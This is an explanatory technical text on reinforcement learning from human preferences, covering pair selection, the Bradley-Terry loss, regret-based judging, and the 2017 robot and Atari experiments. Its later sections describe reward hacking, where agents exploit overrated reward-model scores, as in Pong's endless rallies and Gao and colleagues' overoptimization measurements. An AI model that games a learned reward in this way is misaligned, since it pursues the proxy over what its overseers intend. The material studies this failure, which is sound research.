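The program would choose pair A because the models' predictions differ most on it. On pair C the predictions all favor the same clip, and on pair B they are all close to 50–50. A simpler rule, entropy selection, picks the pairs whose average prediction is closest to 50–50, so it does not distinguish A from B.

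In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse than choosing them at random, even though disagreement seems a sensible guide to where an answer would help. The researchers call the method a crude approximation and do not explain the failures. Ideally, they write, the program would estimate how valuable each answer would be. An uncertain answer is not always valuable, because three models can disagree strongly about a strange movement that the agent will never need.

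Another difficulty is that the models may disagree about a pair that a person cannot judge either. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the example of a clip in which the robot hardly moves. Choosing pairs by disagreement can also select clips that are nearly identical. The *SENIOR* method looks for clips with plenty of movement, and for pairs whose movements clearly differ, on the grounds that people can compare these with more confidence.

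In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose a batch of pairs at once, so several people can answer in parallel. They select the batch using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for picking the measurements that estimate an unknown quantity most precisely. They report that a small number of comparisons gives results competitive with training on the true reward, and they give mathematical guarantees on how quickly the method learns.

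Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, favour pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. They rank pairs from across the agent's stored experience, whereas earlier methods pick from a smaller random batch. This is meant to focus the judge's answers on behaviour that might be good, since the exact order of two bad attempts matters less. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the full system averaged a 76.1 percent success rate over training, compared with 69.3 percent without this selection rule. It also beat disagreement and entropy selection on the tasks where they tried all three.

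Nabail and colleagues used only a scripted judge, which can compare any pair of clips instantly and without confusion. Their results show that correct answers about the chosen pairs help the learner, but not whether a person could give those answers.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did test their method on people. Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee and already has some demonstrations to learn from, but the demonstrator has neglected one aspect of the task, such as keeping away from a person nearby. The program represents the reward as a weighted sum of such aspects, with weights w. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught aspects, discards its conclusions about the neglected one, and chooses the pair that maximises

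I(w; q) = H(w) − E[ H(w | q) ]

Here q is the judge's answer, H(w) measures the current uncertainty about the weights, and the last term is the expected uncertainty after the answer. Uncertainty is now greatest about the neglected aspect, so the program tends to choose clips that differ in that aspect. In simulation, this approach beat the standard version of the method by 13 percent after five comparisons and by 11.3 percent after ten.

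Merker and colleagues could also give the judge a hint about which aspect to look at. In their study with 12 participants, the better-chosen pairs and the hints each improved the learned reward, and they worked especially well together. Hints also reduced the workload that participants reported. But not everyone liked them, and one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted aspect against the others. The simulations supported this concern. When only one aspect had been neglected, results with hints improved at first and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that aspect against the rest.

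### Other kinds of answer

A judge who is willing to do more than choose between two clips can give more information at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets people compare groups of clips. It sorts all the recorded behaviours into a branching diagram, with similar ones close together. The judge picks two groups, moves any clip that seems out of place, and says which group is better. In one earlier system, a single answer about groups of m and n clips counted as m × n comparisons, so two groups of five would give 25. Kompatscher and colleagues build their training data differently.

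In their test, expert users expressed 86.7 percent more preferences in the same time than with ordinary pairs, and the error rate was slightly lower, at 10.8 percent compared with 12.8 percent. The resulting policy was better in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least seven times in ten flips about 17 percent of the time.

A person can also correct the robot directly by taking hold of its arm and guiding it through the movement. Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings from their study with ratings from 12 other people who had corrected a robot this way. Comparing clips was far less physically demanding, scoring 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. There is little sign that choosing between clips takes less thought.

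Judges can also explain themselves in words. In 2017 Leike and colleagues named feedback in ordinary language as a direction for future work, and *Freeform Preference Learning* uses a limited form of it. In one of its tasks, a robot has to move a slice of toast onto a plate with a spatula. The robot may pick up the toast with its gripper in one recording, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Judges who are asked which recording is better overall have to weigh hygiene against clumsiness, and may do it differently each time. Torne and colleagues instead let judges name their own criteria and compare the recordings on each one. A single reward model then learns to score a recording on any criterion given in words.

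For the toast task, judges compared 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels. They answered about 1.85 times as fast as when they gave one overall preference per pair, because they could give several answers after watching the videos once. Across four tasks on a real robot, agents trained on the labeled answers had an average success rate of 75 percent, against 34 percent for agents trained on overall preferences. In most tasks, both groups had a similar number of answers to learn from, so the amount of feedback probably doesn't explain the gap.

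The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for three of the four real-robot tasks, which limited the judges' freedom. Even so, the criteria the judges used changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first checked whether each fold happened at all, and only later looked at wrinkles and alignment.

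## Turning comparisons into a reward

After an hour of judging, the program has several hundred answers about pairs of clips, but the agent needs a numerical reward at every time step, which the reward model has to supply. For the robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, this model was a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It took in the agent's observation and action at one time step and produced a single score. Nobody could provide the right score for a step, so the network was trained to produce scores that would explain the judge's choices.

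### From scores to a probability

Write oₜ for the agent's observation at step t, aₜ for its action, and r̂(oₜ, aₜ) for the score that the reward model gives to that step. The hat marks the score as an estimate. For a clip of k steps, the program adds up the scores:

R = r̂(o₀, a₀) + r̂(o₁, a₁) + … + r̂(oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)

Let R₁ be the sum for the left clip and R₂ the sum for the right one. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the left clip is

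P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(R₁) gives the second, which depends only on the difference between the sums. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to score items from paired comparisons. If the sums are equal, P is one half. Each additional point of difference multiplies the odds by 2.718.

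Suppose the Hopper tips backwards in the left clip, where the predicted rewards for each step sum to 2.0, and hardly moves in the right clip, where they sum to 1.0. The predicted probability that the judge chooses the left clip is then P = exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, or about three times in four.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. A difference of one point in summed reward would equal about 174 Elo points. Their formula gives every step in a clip equal weight, as if the judge did not care when something good happened. They say discounting within the clip would also be reasonable.

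### Measuring the error

The program next compares the prediction with the judge's answer. It stored that answer as a pair of weights, here written μ₁ and μ₂, and it computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −μ₁ log P − μ₂ log(1 − P)

If the judge chose the left clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, so the loss is −log P, using the natural logarithm. This is close to zero if the model gave that choice a probability near 1, and grows as the probability falls toward 0. The program adds up the losses for all the stored answers and adjusts the network's settings in small steps to reduce the total.

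The effect on the two sums is easy to calculate. Each answer pushes R₁ up by an amount proportional to μ₁ − P, and pushes R₂ down by the same amount. (If μ₁ − P is negative, the directions reverse.) For the pair with sums of 2.0 and 1.0:

| Answer | Loss | Direction of change | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is better | 0.31 | R₁ up, R₂ down | 0.27 |
| Right is better | 1.31 | R₁ down, R₂ up | 0.73 |
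| It's a tie | 0.81 | R₁ down, R₂ up | 0.23 |
| Can't tell | none | no change | none |

A human's choice changes the reward model more when the model had given that choice a lower probability. If the human calls a tie, training moves the two clips' predicted reward sums toward each other until they are equal. The loss is then 0.69, the lowest it can be for a tie.

Training pushes the score of every step in a clip equally, since each score counts once in the sum. If the robot did something good in the last five steps of the left clip, the first ten get the same credit. The model can only learn which steps deserve the credit by comparing many clips. Steps that appear about equally often in chosen and rejected clips get pushed both ways and end up with middling scores, while the scores of steps that appear mostly in chosen clips keep rising.

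### Making the fit more reliable

A network with two layers of 64 units has about 5,200 adjustable settings if its inputs are the Hopper's eleven observations and three torques. Training the backflip used 900 human answers. A network that large could overfit, meaning it could reproduce many of the answers by memorising accidental details of the clips, and its scores would then be useless for new behaviour.

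To detect memorising, Christiano and colleagues held back 1/e of the answers, about 37 percent, from each model's training. For the backflip, that would be about 331 of the 900. They also added a penalty on large network settings, known as ℓ₂ regularisation, and varied its strength during training to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A higher ratio is a sign of memorising, which means the penalty should be stronger, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong and the network could learn more from the data. In some tasks, they also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

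The ensemble of three reward models that helps choose pairs for the judge also produces the reward. If the database holds N answers, each model gets N answers drawn from it at random with replacement. For large N, about 1/e of the answers are never drawn for a given model, which presumably explains the size of the held-back set. The program rescales each model's scores to a common average and spread, then takes the mean of the three. Without rescaling, one model could dominate the mean, because models that rank every pair the same way may still produce scores of very different sizes. This can happen when a judge's answers are very consistent, since a model can then keep lowering its loss by stretching all its scores.

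*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that early experiments suggested these additions helped. The paper also includes tests with some of them removed, but the test without an ensemble is hard to interpret. With only one model, there was no disagreement to measure, so the researchers also had to choose the pairs at random, and any change in performance could have come from either difference.

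The last addition allows for careless answers. Under the plain formula, a judge almost never picks a clip whose sum is 10 points lower, but a real person sometimes presses the wrong arrow key however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the judge answers at random:

P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

The 0.05 is there because half of the random answers favor each clip. In the example, P′ is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, and the losses change slightly, to 0.35 for "left is better" and 1.23 for "right is better".

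The change is much larger for lopsided pairs. If the sums differ by 10 and the judge chooses the lower one, the plain formula gives a loss of 10.0 and pushes the sums towards each other with nearly full strength. With the allowance, the loss is 3.0 and the push is less than a thousandth as strong, so the answer is in effect dismissed as a slip. A single correct answer will therefore also barely change the model when it has given a very high probability to the wrong choice.

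Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the 2017 paper gives no reason for choosing 10 percent. When they tried a similar allowance, they estimated its size from the data.

Most later methods have kept the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss, according to Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They propose a different loss, Soft-TAC, partly because cross-entropy comes with no guarantee that wrong answers will leave the best-fitting reward unchanged. Leaving out discounting, their loss for a pair in which the judge chose the left clip is

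1 − tanh(α(R₁ − R₂))

The function tanh ranges from −1 to 1, so no single answer can contribute a loss of more than 2. The parameter α sets how steeply tanh rises. Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong answers do not change the best-fitting reward, provided that the judge is more likely to be right than wrong about every pair. But the proof applies in the limit as α goes to infinity, where the loss only counts the pairs the model ranks wrongly.

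In the paper's tests on a simulated Hopper, a robot arm and a lunar lander, reward models trained with Soft-TAC matched or outperformed models trained with cross-entropy. The paper's formula for the cross-entropy version omits the 10 percent allowance, which also limits the loss from a wrong answer. It would be useful to know how much of Soft-TAC's advantage remains when the allowance is included.

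### What the answers leave open

Even unlimited human comparisons would not determine the reward completely. If the score of every possible step rises by 5, the total for every 15-step clip rises by 75. The difference between any two of these clips stays the same, and so does the predicted probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot distinguish the original scores from the raised ones.

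If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, this is harmless, because the constant raises every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. It matters when an attempt can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. A 5-step route earns −5 and a 20-step route earns −20, so the shorter route is better. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, so the longer route earns more and the best policy never reaches the goal.

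The standard Hopper would have the same problem if the attempt ended whenever the robot tipped too far. The same answers from the judge are consistent with mostly negative scores and with mostly positive ones. If the scores were mostly negative, the agent could do best by falling over at once to stop losing points, but if they were mostly positive, it might avoid any risky movement to keep collecting points.

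The program still has to pick some constant. In the 2017 experiments, it shifted the scores so that their average was zero. Christiano and colleagues justify this by noting that the comparisons do not determine where the scores are centered. They also fixed the standard deviation of the scores at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it does affect how a training algorithm behaves. With a standard deviation of 0.05, they could reuse the settings that worked with the games' real scores.

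Setting the average reward to zero would not make it safe to let episodes end early. In the grid example, every step is worth −1, so after the shift every step is worth 0 and the agent has no reason to go to the goal. Knox and colleagues report that, until they added a workaround, reward models of this kind performed catastrophically in their own grid tasks.

The problem did not arise in the 2017 experiments because the researchers had removed all early endings. They gave a different reason for doing so in their paper, writing that endings leak information about the task, such as the hint that falling is bad. In the robotics tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn about this penalty. In Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal of the restart, so the game appeared continuous to it.

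The two reasons are connected because an early ending acts as a punishment when the scores are mostly positive and as a reward when they are mostly negative, and the comparisons don't determine which is the case. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant is partly why researchers in this field so often use attempts of fixed length.

Comparisons can also fail to show how much better one result is than another. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who never makes mistakes will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the rankings do not show which action is best.

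The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward difference from how often judges choose the worse clip. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a judge would pick the safe result over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a prize of 11 about once in 59,900. Nobody collects that many answers, and the 10 percent allowance would hide such a small difference. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on a particular pattern of errors "an undesirable crutch". Longer clips can reduce the problem. If one clip contains both a win and a loss and another contains neither, even the answer of a judge who never errs shows whether the prize is bigger than the loss.

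### Do people prefer the clip with more reward?

The derivation so far assumes that a judge's preference depends on the reward collected during the clip, which Knox and colleagues doubt. They describe two clips of a fast-moving car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward in the second clip, while the car in the first has lost nothing yet. The summed-reward model therefore predicts that judges will prefer the first clip, though most people would presumably choose the second.

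Their alternative is that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from situation s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Here R is the reward collected during the clip. A clip in which the agent does everything right has a regret of zero, and any mistake makes it positive. The predicted probability has the same form as before, with regret in place of summed reward and the sign reversed:

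P = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

In the earlier grid, where each step has a reward of −1, two clips might both start five steps from the goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in the left clip and two steps away from it in the right clip. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The best policy would collect −5 from the starting point, −3 from where the left clip ends and −7 from where the right clip ends. The left clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the right clip's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the left clip a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

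Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of answers based on regret always contains enough information to recover the best policy. This holds even if the judge makes no errors and attempts end early, because adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are best, and therefore the regret of each clip.

To find out how people choose, the researchers recruited 143 participants online and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each ordinary move cost a dollar or two in fuel. Coins earned a dollar and roadblocks cost one. Participants practised driving the van and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers discarded 58 participants who scored poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That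 left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

| Model of the judge | Average loss on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model did, but neither predicted them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57 percent, as a geometric average, compared with 54 percent for summed reward. Pairs with the same difference in summed reward gave more direct evidence against that model, because people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

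The study probably exaggerates how often the difference would matter, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. They also removed nearly two-thirds of the participants, and those who remained knew the rules and the value of everything on the map. These conditions suit the regret model, which assumes that a judge can tell good play from bad.

Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the answers and tested the resulting policies. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced nearly optimal driving, though the regret model almost always did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had already added a second batch of answers chosen specifically to improve the summed-reward model, because its policies did worse than driving at random with only the first batch.

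Regret is hard to compute because it requires V, which depends on the best policy for a reward the program has not learned yet. For the delivery game, Knox and colleagues approximated V using a stock of ready-made policies and a reward with only six adjustable weights. They acknowledge that this was slower to compute and may be hard to extend to complex tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback) concedes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to use and much research already builds on it.

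*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), which presents a method without a reward model, objects to regret because the judge may not know the best policy either. It suggests that a judge adds the reward in the clip to an estimate of how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. The judge then only has to imagine the present behaviour continuing, which seems more realistic for someone watching a one-legged robot. But the formula ignores how good the starting position was, so a clip gets credit for beginning near the goal. Knox and colleagues had tested a similar formula, which also ignored the start but used the best policy's future reward, and regret did as well or better when they used it to learn rewards.

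*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines how much harm it does to assume that people judge by summed reward when they really judge by regret. The formula for regret suggests that the harm is fairly small. With its sign reversed, regret is R + V(end) − V(start), where R is the real reward and V is a fixed score for each situation. The change in V has the same form as the safe kind of shaping bonus that would have avoided the trouble in CoastRunners, so adding it leaves the best policy unchanged. A model that treats these answers as judgements of summed reward would learn to give points for making progress, and in principle an agent could still learn the right behaviour from it. The unknown constant would remain a problem in tasks that end early, and a judge's mistaken ideas about what leads to success would carry over into the reward.

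The 2017 contractors may have judged clips more as the summed-reward model assumes than Knox's participants did, since they were told to consider only what happened in the clip. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves and knew how their algorithm would use the answers, but anyone who saw the robot about to land on its head would probably still take the landing into account.

### From whole clips back to single steps

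The judge's answers constrain only the sum of the scores in each clip, but the agent receives the score of each step separately. If a clip of five steps sums to 2.0, the model could have given each step 0.4, or the first step 2.0 and the others 0, or the first step 4.0, the second −2.0 and the others 0. All of these fit the judge's answer equally well. Other clips narrow down the possibilities, because one network has to score all of them, but a few hundred answers can still leave many possibilities open.

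Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch badly weakens what an agent can learn from preferences. Their method avoids single-step scores when it updates the policy. It first fits a model to the comparisons in the usual way, though the model's scores stand for advantage, which is the regret of a single step with its sign reversed. It then trains the policy to imitate recorded clips, giving every action in a clip the same weight:

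weight = exp(A / λ)

A is the clip's total advantage, and λ controls how much more weight the best clips get. With λ at 1, clips with totals of 2.0 and 1.0 get weights of 7.39 and 2.72, so the policy copies the first clip's actions 2.7 times as strongly as the second's. The program sets λ automatically so that a chosen share of the data, such as 10 percent, effectively contributes to the update.

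Taranovic and colleagues used ten simulated robot-arm tasks to compare this with updates that applied the same kind of model one step at a time. They tried both a simple network that scores each step separately and a Transformer that processes the steps of a clip together.

| Comparisons | Type of network | Success with whole-clip updates | Success with single-step updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
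| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

In another test, Taranovic and colleagues varied the clip length. The two kinds of update are identical for clips of one step. As clips grew longer, single-step updates got much worse, with most of the decline happening by about 16 steps, while whole-clip updates declined far less. The robotics clips in the 2017 work had 15 to 60 steps, so they fall in the range where this test found single-step scores least useful.

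The comparison with other methods is less one-sided. With 500 comparisons, PAWS averaged 78 percent on the robot-arm tasks, compared with 73.5 percent for the best rival, Preference Transformer. On the Hopper, also with 500 comparisons, the simple version of PAWS scored 637, but the Transformer version of PAWS scored 563, just behind a rival's 571, although the paper claims that both versions beat every rival. A scripted judge made nearly all of these comparisons. In a small test with human judges, ten people each judged 50 pairs for two tasks. PAWS was clearly ahead at opening a door, with 86 percent success against 77 percent for the best rival, but the difference at pressing a button was well within the margin of error.

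These experiments probably make single-step scores look worse than the backflip would. PAWS learns from a fixed collection of recordings, and its single-step version weights how strongly to copy each action by that action's score alone. The Hopper's agent practised in the simulator and tried to increase its total reward over many steps. If the reward model credits a good flip to the wrong moment, an agent that performs the whole flip still receives the reward. The mistake matters more if the agent learns to repeat the credited moment without the rest of the flip, for instance by pushing off repeatedly without turning over.

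The recordings also suited PAWS because they came from four policies ranging from poor to expert. The quality of the behaviour was therefore fairly steady within each clip, and weighting every action equally did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions, as in an early backflip attempt with a strong take-off and a crash landing.

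## Training the robot on the learned reward

Once the reward model can score every step, the robot can train on those scores as it would on any other reward. The main complication is that the scores keep changing, because the judge keeps answering questions while the robot learns.

### Three processes at once

The system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy controls the robot in the simulator, the reward model scores each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. The second cuts clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to the judge in pairs. The third refits the reward model to the judge's stored answers and sends the new settings back to the first process.

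The processes run without waiting for one another, so the robot can keep practising with the latest version of the reward model while a judge takes a break. In the Atari games, the program typically processed one answer for every ten steps of play, cycling repeatedly through the stored answers.

Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and the Atari agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C). Both are policy gradient methods. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action. After running the policy for a while, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. The researchers chose these methods because they work well when the reward function changes during training. One likely reason they do is that each update uses recent behaviour scored by the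 current reward model, so outdated scores soon stop being used.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that a very different kind of algorithm also works. Their follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also gave the agent recordings of expert play. The agent learned from a store of up to a million past steps. These steps were stored without rewards, and the current reward model scored each one afresh whenever the agent learned from it.

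### Exploration and the timing of questions

A policy gradient method can only reinforce actions that the policy tries, so it depends on random variation. That variation normally shrinks during training, as the policy settles on the actions that have brought the most reward so far. With a learned reward, the judge's answers may change which actions bring the most reward after the policy has settled. A Hopper that has become very consistent at small backward hops, for instance, will seldom produce the extra rotation that the judge has just started to prefer.

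TRPO usually keeps a policy from settling too early by limiting how far a single update can move it. Christiano and colleagues thought this might not be enough with a changing reward, so they added an entropy bonus, a small payment for keeping the choice of actions varied:

objective = predicted reward + 0.01 × H(π)

The entropy H(π) is high when many actions have a reasonable chance of being chosen and low when one action is much more likely than the rest. The researchers used an entropy bonus of 0.001 instead of 0.01 for one robot, the Swimmer. This bonus was the only setting of the reinforcement learning algorithms that they adjusted.

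The timing of the comparisons involves a similar trade-off. If nearly all of them come early, the reward model learns only about the agent's early behaviour. If too few come early, the agent first learns from almost arbitrary scores and may get stuck with a bad policy. To make this less likely in Atari, the program collected 500 comparisons of random play and fitted the reward model to them before the agent started training.

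After an opening batch, the program asked questions less and less often. For the robots, the rate after T steps was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

This formula halves the rate after two million steps and cuts it to a tenth after 18 million. Ibarz and colleagues used the same kind of formula with 5 million in place of 2 million, and spread 6,300 answers over 50 million steps. By that formula, about 1,820 of the answers come in the first 5 million steps and about 250 in the last 5 million.

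The human judges were contractors who worked at uneven rates, so they followed these schedules only roughly. Christiano and colleagues attribute the ordinary Hopper's irregular progress to one contractor's departure from the schedule.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on standard tasks with a known reward. They trained some agents on human answers and some on a scripted judge's answers, hiding the true reward from both groups, and trained others on the true reward itself. They then compared all the agents on the true reward.

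On eight simulated robot tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to running on four legs, agents trained on 700 answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than scripted ones, though in the worst case 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 scripted ones. Training on the learned reward was less stable and varied more between runs, but average performance was comparable.

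The human results are weaker evidence than the scripted ones because each human result comes from a single run, while each scripted result is an average of five. On two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, one of the researchers did the judging because time was short.

With 1,400 scripted answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it rewards any behaviour that typically precedes high reward. This fits how the reward model learns, since an answer raises the score of every step in the chosen clip, including those leading up to the success.

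The seven Atari games were harder. Agents learned from 5,500 human answers, again in one run per game, or from scripted answers, averaged over three runs. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not simply read it. (The paper lists 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted answers for these games too, but this looks like a slip, since it goes on to discuss results with 3,300.)

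| Game | Scripted judge compared with training on the game score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never matched it, but improved substantially |
| Enduro | Struggled, as did training on the score |

In most games, human answers worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of scripted ones. Often 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues give three possible reasons: judges made mistakes, several contractors judged the same run by different standards, and their uneven working hours concentrated the answers on a few stages of the agent's progress. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues are blunter than the paper, writing that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games,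 such as Q*bert and Breakout.

### Why people sometimes beat the true reward

Human answers worked better than the scripted judge's answers on the Ant task and better than the game score in Enduro because people rewarded useful intermediate steps. They favored clips in which the Ant stood upright or the Enduro car caught up with another car. The scripted judge only added the Ant's simple bonus for standing to the rest of the clip's reward, and in Enduro it had no basis for choosing between two clips when neither contained a pass.

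However, the Enduro result depends partly on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues note that DQN, an older algorithm, does about as well when trained on the game's real score as their agent did when trained on human answers. When Ibarz and colleagues combined a version of DQN with a scripted judge, it scored about 1,600 points without any help from people, whereas the 2017 agent had scored 0 with a scripted judge. Evidently, an agent that explores better can find the first few passes on its own.

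Rewarding intermediate steps can also backfire. Of the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues tested, BeamRider was the only one where the agent did better with human answers than with scripted ones. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

### What happens when the comparisons stop early

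A judge sees very little of what the agent does, so the reward model has to estimate the value of the rest. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of them, or 0.55 percent. Leike and colleagues give a figure of around 0.1 percent, which is too low for these games.

Some of the reward model's estimates will be too high and others too low, but the agent seeks out the high ones. Suppose that five untried movements are all worth 0, and the reward model scores them at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. An agent that tries all five will learn the movement scored 2, which the model overrates most. It will avoid the one scored −2, so the judge will probably never see it and that error will remain too. The more thoroughly the agent searches, the more likely it is to find something that the reward model badly overrates. This is reward hacking, as in the boat race,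 but here the faulty reward comes from a trained network, so nobody can find the fault by reading a formula.

New comparisons can correct the overrated movement once it starts to appear in the clips. To test how much this matters, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents only on comparisons collected at the start of training. A scripted judge gave 700 answers for each robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. These agents performed poorly, even though every answer was correct. As an agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and pursuing that part could lead to bizarre behaviour.

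In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence over and over. This may be because a beginner misses the ball constantly and hardly ever scores, so the early clips contain many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for. A person could have corrected this by comparing a few clips of rallies with clips of scored points, but the agent only began to rally after the comparisons had stopped.

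The problem can also arise when the comparisons cover a whole training run. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs with the full schedule of 6,800 answers and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had developed alongside them, even though a fully trained reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with the predicted reward rising sharply while the game score collapsed.

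The frozen models had learned from clips of one agent's progress, and the new agent progressed differently. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the models' rewards matched the game score better when summed over 1,000 steps than over 25. A model can get the long-run total about right while giving the reward slightly too early or too late. An agent can exploit this by repeating the part of an action that the model rewards without finishing the action and earning the points.

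### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Their policy writes an answer to an instruction, and the reward model scores it. Human judges would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then trained policies using the smaller models' scores as the reward.

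To measure how far training had moved a policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀ is the policy before this training, π is the policy afterwards, and the average is over answers y that π produces. If π is 20 times as likely as π₀ to produce each of these answers, D is log 20, or about 3. The formulas use d = √D.

Gao and colleagues tried two ways of pursuing the predicted reward. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the policy alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Writing R for the gain in true quality, they found

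best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α sets how quickly true quality rises at first and β how strongly it turns down later. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4 (invented values):

| d | D | True gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
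| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

The predicted reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. Anyone watching only the predicted reward would see steady progress, even though almost all the real gain has disappeared by the last row.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it gives an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which they acknowledge is probably wrong.

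They also considered why quality falls instead of just levelling off. Suppose the predicted reward is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with a high predicted reward then partly selects for lucky noise, and the real share of any predicted gain is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, three quarters of the predicted gain is real. That share is always positive, so this kind of noise slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. The Pong rally looks like the same kind of failure.

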